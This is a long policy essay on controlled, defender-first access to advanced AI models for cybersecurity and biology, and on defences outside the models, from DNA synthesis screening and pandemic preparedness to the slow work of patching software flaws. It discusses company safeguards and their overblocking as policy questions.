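Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, along with Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which would use the model to find and fix flaws in their systems. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

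Under defender-first access, a developer lets people who protect important systems use a new ability before attackers can get anything similar. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

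Besides the thousands of flaws partners found, Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. These finds are impressive, but several steps remain between finding a flaw and preventing an attack.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A comparable open model, GLM-5.3, came out in September, so the first partners had a head start of about five months and those who joined in June about three. Most other security teams could not apply to use a Mythos model directly until 6 October, when Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program and began moving Glasswing members to its Specialized Access level. But the teams newly admitted got a stronger model than Mythos Preview, so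 they may still have had an advantage over attackers using GLM-5.3.

How much those months help depends on how many flaws defenders can fix in that time. A model can find flaws faster than people can check and fix them, and by June Anthropic considered checking and fixing to be the bottleneck. If a company already has more reports than its engineers can handle, another month of searching adds little.

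The order in which organisations get access also matters. Microsoft and the maintainers of Linux are good places to start because their fixes protect everyone who installs them, including people without access to Mythos. These fixes do less for a water company that relies on unusual old equipment. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200 organisations.

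OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* applies the same idea to biology by offering advanced models to vetted developers of biodefence tools and to government partners. Defenders might need a much longer head start in biology, since vaccines take longer to prepare than software fixes.

### Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Anthropic let the public use Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, for most purposes. Filters looked for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, and passed them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes the arrangement. For a scientist whose request is redirected by mistake, a weaker answer is usually better than none. Someone with bad intentions whose request is redirected gets no better help than a model already on sale would have given.

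At first, Anthropic told Fable 5 users about the switch in every field except distillation. AI researchers objected that Anthropic was misleading them, since they could not tell which model had answered. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release.

The filters also stopped a good deal of legitimate work. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that some ordinary security work would go to the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that when Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter after the June directive, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted programming more. Anthropic said it would try to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

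The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still differ only in their safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The safeguards therefore seem to make little difference to most scientists. The effect on virologists could be much larger than this average across many fields, because their questions are the most likely to set off the filter. Anthropic runs a separate verification programme that lets life scientists apply for the less restricted model.

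### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and announced in April that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Blue and Red access replaced the earlier levels in August. By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI has since promised Blue access to every verified government body. On 5 November, it released its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, at first only to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

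OpenAI reports that it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system. One early customer said that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models had not managed after weeks of occasional effort. But the specialised model did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Defenders who get only Blue access may therefore lose little in everyday work.

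OpenAI controls access in biology more tightly. In April it offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, only to qualified business customers in the United States. Eligible organisations anywhere have been able to get it since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). They must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit use to approved people in a secure setting. A separate programme gives organisations access to OpenAI's general-purpose models for biology and requires them to name someone to watch for insider threats.

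In one test of predicting what RNA sequences do, the best of GPT-Rosalind's ten attempts ranked above 95% of human experts, so approved scientists get something valuable. It is harder to measure how well the checks keep dangerous people out, because an impostor who succeeds looks like any other customer. Limiting access to organisations should at least exclude most lone amateurs, along with some independent researchers who mean no harm.

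### Restricting findings in cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also had to decide what to do with dangerous knowledge they already had. They had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The National Security Agency then asked them to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), Digg's summary of a New York Times report.

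The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and it did not announce a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, responds to calls for a slowdown. It supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. This objection applies more to the agency's request than to the companies' decision, since the companies can keep the details private for a while and continue the research.

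Secrecy probably works less well for a finding than for a model. A mathematical idea may fit on a few pages, and another team can discover it independently. If other developers' models catch up in mathematics as quickly as they have in hacking, the companies may have only months before someone else finds the same weaknesses. Replacing widely used encryption usually takes years, and the people who design the replacement, many of whom work outside the United States, need to know what is wrong with the old version. The agency both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it may not always want a weakness fixed quickly.

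### Objections to controlled access

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. Axios similarly calls Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic now sells its own security product and also decides which other security firms may use its best models. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, which gives it influence over foreign companies' defences too.

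OpenAI's answer is to use clear, objective criteria and automated identity checks, because it thinks nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Published criteria are fairer than private lobbying, but the companies still write them and can change them, and an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can only apply again after seven days. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. If that body could also hear appeals, it would address much more of the objection than better criteria alone.

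Stimson also worries that restricting models takes money and attention away from fixing weak systems. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The cut would hurt cybersecurity, but it isn't clear that access controls caused it. Glasswing also used its head start to fix systems, and Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

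Small organisations and poorer countries have more reason to complain. All of Glasswing's launch partners were American. Applicants for Anthropic's Red Team Access need certificates, accreditations or similar evidence that a small firm in a poor country may not have, and individuals cannot apply. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations with limited resources, such as water utilities and community banks, but it is starting with the United States. Anthropic has a $35 million fund for groups that secure open-source software, which people use worldwide.

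Organisations excluded from the strongest models still benefit when big suppliers fix products such as Windows or Linux, but those fixes don't help with software that a local company wrote for a local hospital. Defenders in that position may do better with an open model, which they can run cheaply and adapt without anyone's approval. Restricting open models as well would leave these defenders worse off.

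Monitoring also creates a privacy problem. A security team's questions may reveal flaws it has not yet fixed, so a developer that stores those questions holds information attackers would want. Passport scans and selfies add to the risk. Anthropic is developing a system that stores and automatically checks the records on the customer's own infrastructure. This would remove much of the danger of central storage, but until it is generally available, customers mostly have to choose between privacy and access.

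The last objection is that access restrictions stop mattering once an open model catches up. Supporters of defender-first access can mostly agree, since they want restrictions to last only until defenders have used their head start. Each new frontier model can give defenders another head start. By the same reasoning, a developer should loosen its restrictions on an ability when an equally good open model appears, because the restrictions then mainly block honest users. Those users can switch to the open model, as Hugging Face did after its break-in in July. Safeguards on the public version would still deter some casual misuse, but strict checks on professionals would be harder to justify.

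## Defences against biological misuse outside the AI model

Even with excellent advice from an AI model, an attacker has to obtain biological material, make something harmful from it and infect people. Defences at these stages work the same way whichever model gave the advice, so they remain useful after a dangerous capability has spread. A company that sells DNA receives the same order whether the customer planned it with a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, and an air filter removes a virus however it was made. Many of these defences also help against laboratory accidents and natural epidemics.

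### How synthesis screening works

Most laboratories that need long pieces of DNA order them from a company, which makes them to the sequence requested. Others print DNA on site with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. Synthesis screening means checking what a customer orders and who the customer is.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a search through more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, none of which looked as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it reveals far more about the buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the essay, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But the falling price of DNA supports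 their concern. Scientists who recreated a virus from scratch in 2002 spent $300,000, and the equivalent DNA would cost less than $1,000 today.

When a DNA synthesis company receives an order, software compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks the customer, for instance by looking up their institution, publications and any sanctions against them. If neither check raises a concern, the company fills the order.

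If screening flags a DNA order, a person reviews it. Battelle's *Why Do Some Organizations Screen DNA Voluntarily?*, a blog post from a company that sells screening software, describes the recommended follow-up. The reviewer verifies the information, contacts the customer or screens the sequence again, and then decides whether to ship. Many flagged orders are presumably innocent, since people who develop vaccines and tests need DNA from dangerous viruses. If doubts remain, the company refuses the order and can report it to the police. It also keeps records, which could help investigators trace an attack.

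Checking sequences is cheap, and several free tools exist. Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so human review could add 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, while AI-assisted review would add less than 2%.

### Who screens voluntarily

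Companies began screening before any government required it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the recreation of poliovirus in 2002, after which private organisations developed screening software that companies could choose to use. Many large firms now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to follow a common protocol. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), the consortium represents most of the world's capacity for making genes.

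An attacker needs only one company, though, and covering most of the capacity may still leave out many companies. IFP counts roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA, about 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU.

Providers have a commercial reason not to screen orders, because they would pay for the checks while everyone else got most of the benefit. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and if someone did, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA to the company that made it. Firms that screen can also lose business to those that don't, so many responsible companies want governments to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June supporting compulsory screening, whose signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic,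 Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as Nobel laureates and makers of synthetic DNA.

### The American policy of November 2026

The United States first tied DNA synthesis screening to federal research funding in 2024. As ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, researchers with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework. But suppliers only had to declare that they screened orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

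The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new duties. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions.

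An institution that breaks the policy's rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. NIST will test suppliers itself instead of relying on their assurances. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

The policy's biggest gap is that it covers only people and organisations with federal funding. A supplier that serves both funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to start screening. A lone amateur is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy affects misuse by non-experts mostly through suppliers that choose to screen all their customers.

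Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations in a *Science* report, which *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises for Chinese readers. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older benchtop machines but does not require them to.

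Only Congress can extend the duty to every supplier. The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill's maximum penalties as $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. A bipartisan House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

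Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into one bill that passes early in the next Congress. The Commerce Department would then have a year to write the rules, so a requirement for the whole American market is unlikely before 2028.

### British and European rules

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who makes or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but it is still not legally binding. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering legislation. One option was to amend existing laws to require suppliers to establish that their customers were legitimate.

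According to IFP, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that every £1 spent on compulsory screening would save £3.50 by preventing deaths, illness and economic damage. It put the net benefit at about £150 million a year over 20 years. The estimate depends heavily on how many pandemics screening would prevent, which nobody can measure. But the potential losses are so large that screening could pay for itself even if it reduced the risk only slightly.

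The EU's planned Biotech Act, a package that mostly loosens regulation, includes screening as one of its main security provisions. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three approaches: voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and public purchasing, and a requirement that every provider screen. The US policy from November takes the second approach, and the two bills in Congress take the third.

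One country's rules can also influence suppliers elsewhere. The Senate bill and the White House policy both affect access to a large market, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that such requirements could spread screening around the world without a treaty. IFP knows of at least one German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American grants.

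### How well screening works

Screening can fail because a company doesn't do it, or because its software or staff miss a dangerous order. The IFP essay describes a 2025 study in which many providers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other experts disputed the study's method. The essay says several unpublished studies reached a similar overall conclusion, including one its authors took part in with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium.

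EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes the consortium's plan to place orders as customers with different backgrounds, for sequences with different levels of risk, and see how providers respond. Keeping the results private makes sense because a list of careless suppliers would help attackers, but outsiders then have to trust people who already favour compulsory screening. Regular tests by NIST could improve on this if it published overall rates without naming companies.

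The public evidence about screening software is better. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could produce versions of dangerous sequences that screening programs often missed. They worked with the programs' makers to fix the gap before publishing. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an online reference page that describes the study secondhand, reports that the programs missed more than 75% of the sequences before the fix and caught about 97% afterwards. It does not specify whether the first figure is an average or the result for the weakest program, so it is clearer that detection improved than by how much.

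The study did not show that the missed sequences would have been harmful. IFP notes that harmless proteins altered in a similar way did not reliably keep their function in later laboratory work.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test of four repaired screening programs. Two performed robustly without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Horvitz still recommends new screening methods because AI design tools will keep improving. One possibility is software that predicts what a sequence would do, rather than only measuring how closely it resembles a known threat.

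Sentinel Bio has become somewhat more cautious about screening. In November, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in biology and AI had already forced the organisation to change its strategy. They added that screening might one day become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would be willing to put their effort elsewhere. Sentinel Bio is already starting a programme on other suppliers, including contract and automated laboratories, and wants better ways to pass warnings to the police.

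### Is screening only as strong as the least careful provider?

IFP argues that screening by 199 companies is still useful if a 200th fills every order, because besides blocking orders, screening can deter people from trying and alert the police to those who do.

A rough calculation shows when this reply succeeds. Let *c* be the share of providers that screen, and *e* the chance that their screening catches a dangerous order. An attacker who picks a provider at random gets through with probability 1 − *ce*. Suppose that after each refusal the police stop the attacker with probability *r*, and that otherwise the attacker tries again at random. The chance of eventually succeeding is

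(1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce* + *r* × *ce*).

If 80% of providers screen orders, screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and half of refusals lead to an arrest, an attacker who keeps trying succeeds 44% of the time. If only 20% of providers screen, the attacker succeeds 90% of the time. If refusals never lead to an arrest, a patient attacker always succeeds eventually, unless every provider screens perfectly. Refusing an order without reporting it therefore does little to stop a determined attacker, which makes the reporting duties in the new American policy especially valuable.

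Sentinel Bio commissioned a more detailed model from the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande, and this one also includes deterrence. In it, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% makes almost no difference, but the benefit rises quickly above 50% or 60%. IFP recommends that more than 80% of companies screen by 2030, and accepts that some risk would remain even then.

All this assumes that attackers can't tell which companies screen. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison is imperfect, because a professional thief steals many cars and will probably take one with a transmitter eventually, while an attacker may need only one successful purchase. Certification also makes secrecy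 harder, because honest customers have to know which suppliers qualify. A national law avoids much of this problem, because an attacker would have to assume that any supplier in the country might screen.

The objection is therefore strongest where screening is voluntary and refused customers face no consequences. It applies less to non-experts than to professionals, who are more likely to know the market or have other sources of material.

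### RAND's layered roadmap

Some attackers will get past screening, so planners want several barriers in a row. Two 2026 articles cover the same RAND report on this subject, whose lead author is Steph Guerra. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), published by Axios in August, describes nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026), published in October, describes a layered defence with nine parts.

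Together, the nine measures aim to manage access to dangerous information, make materials harder to get, spot signs of misuse early, and deter people from trying. Guerra proposes one of them, tiered access to the biological data most useful for misuse, so that legitimate scientists could still work with it. Another would combine warnings from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. A strange chatbot conversation or an unusual DNA order may mean nothing on its own, but the two together could justify a closer look. Sharing such information would also expose innocent researchers to suspicion, so it would need carefully designed privacy rules.

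RAND sorts attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose science is close to America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but it would mostly fail against a state, which other governments would have to deter instead.

The report covers only catastrophes at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, and focuses on preventing a release. It therefore gives less guidance on smaller attacks, which an amateur is more likely to manage. RAND expects the hardest measures to take more than four years to build. If open models follow closed ones in biology as quickly as they do in hacking, those measures will be finished years after the adaptation buffer ends.

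The report treats public health mainly as a deterrent, on the reasoning that an attack is less attractive if it will probably fail. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report from the same month, takes its title from this idea and covers detection, readiness and response. The argument seems more convincing for governments and organised groups than for a lone attacker, who may know nothing about a country's stockpiles. But preparations limit the damage even if they deter nobody.

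### Early detection

An epidemic grows exponentially at first, so detecting it even slightly earlier can help a great deal. If infections double every three days, health authorities who discover an outbreak two weeks sooner face about one twenty-fifth as many infections.

Wastewater testing can warn of an outbreak. Many viruses pass from infected people into the sewers, so a sample from one treatment plant can cover hundreds of thousands of people, including those who never see a doctor. Most programmes test for a short list of known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads the genetic material of everything in the sample, so it could reveal an engineered virus that nobody knew to look for. However, most of that material comes from harmless microbes, so a laboratory has to sequence a great deal of it to find a rare virus, and many people may already be ill by the time the signal is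 clear.

Clinical sequencing analyses samples from patients, especially those whose illness ordinary tests can't explain. These samples usually contain much more of the pathogen than sewage does, and doctors can trace the patient's contacts. But it misses people without symptoms and those who don't seek care, and it works only if hospitals send samples promptly.

Both methods can start fairly quickly where laboratories already exist. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched a national wastewater system in September 2020, less than a year into the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2023 it awarded a five-year testing contract worth $38 million, a tiny fraction of what a pandemic costs. Emergency pandemic money paid for much of the early network, so keeping it running depends on regular funding that politicians find easy to cut when there is no pandemic.

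Support for this work may be recovering. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving biosecurity efforts years after it cut the departments responsible for them. In the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), a panel at the Atlantic Council calls for investment in AI-enabled surveillance and diagnostics, and in forensic methods that could identify who made a pathogen.

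Detection protects people only if someone acts on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to certain kinds of threat. If officials wait for proof before they warn the public, they can lose the two weeks that better sensors gained.

### Protective equipment

Respirators work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet. An N95 mask filters out at least 95% of fine test particles if it fits closely. It costs around a dollar in bulk and is meant for short use. A reusable rubber respirator costs perhaps $20 to $50 and can last for years if its owner replaces the filters, so it is better suited to a long emergency.

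Workers can put on protective equipment the same day if it is already in their hospital or power station, but otherwise they may wait months for factories to expand. In early 2020, the American national stockpile had only about 1% of the masks officials thought the country would need in a severe pandemic.

A larger reserve of respirators would be affordable. For illustration, giving 20 million essential workers a $30 respirator each would cost $600 million, not counting storage, spare filters and training. If those workers stayed healthy, a country could keep its food, water, electricity and hospitals going while it waited for a vaccine. But governments tend to buy masks during an emergency and let the stock run down afterwards.

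The main weakness of respirators is that people must wear them properly, for long hours and before they know they are in danger. In a slow, silent outbreak, few people would put one on in time. Respirators are also impractical for small children and during meals.

### Cleaner indoor air

Air cleaning works without anyone having to notice a threat. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter indoor air, or use ultraviolet light to inactivate viruses and bacteria. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of an airborne pathogen is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which the system removes it. If that rate rises from the equivalent of two air changes an hour to six, people breathe in about a third as much of the pathogen.

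In 2023 the CDC recommended at least five changes of clean air an hour in occupied buildings. A portable filter can help a classroom reach that level within days, for a few hundred dollars plus electricity and replacement filters. Rebuilding the ventilation of a large old building can take years and cost far more. Far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, could clean the air while people are in the room, but researchers are still studying its long-term safety and its effect on indoor air chemistry.

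Cleaner air would also reduce colds, flu and exposure to smoke, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came. No single body pays for it. American schools could spend pandemic relief money on ventilation, but their main deadline for committing it passed in September 2024. A landlord or employer pays for an upgrade, but most of the benefit goes to tenants, their families and everyone they might have infected. Building codes could solve this for new buildings, but those would take decades to replace the old ones.

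Filters do less for two people talking face to face, and nothing against a disease that spreads through food, water or touch.

### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines can end an emergency that masks and filters only slow, but they take the longest to arrive because developers usually need to know the pathogen first. Scientists published the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first volunteers in a vaccine trial received a dose in March. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised vaccines in December, about 11 months after the genome was published. This was much faster than for any earlier vaccine against a new disease, but IFP notes that low-income countries went more than two years without adequate coverage.

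Governments and the vaccine coalition CEPI want to cut the 11 months to 100 days. Developers would prepare vaccine designs for whole families of viruses, arrange trials in advance and keep factories ready. The vaccine would still arrive after the first wave of a fast epidemic unless something else held the disease back. If cases doubled every three days, one infection would double 33 times in 100 days, enough to exceed the world's population, though real epidemics slow down well before that as people become immune or avoid each other.

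Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to expand biological defences deserves at least as much attention as the threat. But AI might help most with the early steps of vaccine development, which can already be quick. Scientists designed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, and most of the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing.

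Antibody treatments can protect exposed people within hours of a dose, before their own immune systems could respond. But they are expensive, and a small change in the virus can make them useless. Broad antiviral drugs could be stockpiled before anyone knows which virus will be the threat, but few existing drugs work against many kinds of virus.

The US government has not consistently funded rapid vaccine development. In August 2025, the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines were among the first against COVID-19 because developers can adapt them quickly to a new virus.

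The objection that countermeasures arrive late is therefore correct for new vaccines and for anything a government orders after an outbreak starts. But respirators already in a cupboard and filters already running in a school can slow an epidemic while factories make the vaccine. IFP similarly presents screening as a way to buy time, because vaccines, treatments and protective equipment will take years to develop and deploy. In the *Science* report that 王 summarises, Gronvall supports screening as one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

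## Defences against cyberattacks by unskilled attackers

Defences against hacking, like those against biological attacks, can work no matter which AI model the attacker uses. Much of the work is fixing software flaws before anyone uses them to break in. AI has made flaws much easier for both defenders and attackers to find, so security now depends more on how quickly people can fix them and install the fixes.

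### From discovery to installation

Someone who discovers a software flaw, or vulnerability, reports it to the software's maintainers, who write and release a fix, called a patch. Until users install the patch, an attacker who knows about the flaw may be able to use it against them.

AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws more than other parts of defence. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

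Reporting flaws is slower than finding them, because somebody should first check that each flaw is real. Anthropic uses six outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the software's maintainers. By October 2026, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. Skipping the check leaves that work to the maintainers, many of them volunteers, who already receive many worthless reports written by AI.

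Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes about two weeks to fix on average. A model can draft a patch quickly, but a maintainer still has to check that the patch fixes the flaw and doesn't break other programs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Business customers used an Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

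AI helps least with installing security updates. A hospital has to check that an update won't disable a scanner, and find a time when staff can do without the machine. Some old equipment no longer receives updates. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted at least a third of English hospital trusts, although Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. The ratings agency Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

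People who find software flaws usually keep the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever is sooner. This gives users time to install the patch. But the patch can alert attackers to the flaw, and a strong AI model shortens the time they need to exploit it. Better AI can therefore help a software company fix its product while endangering customers who are slow to update.

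### What the 2026 figures count

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Even specialists underestimated the rise. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a mid-year forecast of roughly 66,000 for the whole year, already 46% above the original forecast.

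These figures count CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. An entry may describe a serious flaw in widely used software or a minor one in a program that few people have installed. The count also depends on reporting habits, which changed during the year. It is weak evidence about whether software has become less safe, because most of these flaws existed before they were catalogued, and maintainers can repair only the ones they know about.

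Clubic also reports that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. The figure comes from Garrity (2026), *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck study of the first half of the year. Garrity divided the 495 flaws newly known to be exploited by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. Some of those 495 had been public for years, so 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will exploit a given new flaw. The figure also leaves out attacks nobody has detected.

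The ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 because the number of published flaws grew much faster than the number of exploited ones. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with earlier years. So, at least up to June, AI had not caused a comparable surge in attacks on new flaws.

That is reassuring, but a steady percentage still means more exploited flaws as the total grows. If attackers exploited 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, that would be about 1,400, nearly three times the number Garrity counted by mid-year. Attackers also seem to be getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. And the study ended before open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview in September.

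Microsoft's figures are more encouraging because they measure repairs. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* reports that the company fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that it credits language models for the volume. A well-staffed company can evidently speed up repair as well as discovery. One update can contain many patches, so customers don't need to install 1,400 of them separately, but larger updates give them more to test.

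### The results of Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, offers the most detailed public record of this bottleneck. Anthropic keeps a ledger of flaws that its models found in open-source software. In early November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure".

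The 217 is too low as a count of repairs. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 | Most have had no outside review |
| Reviewed by security firms | 6,376 | The firms judged 94.2% of them real |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, and some may be false alarms |
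| Patched by maintainers | 629 | Users may not have installed the patches |

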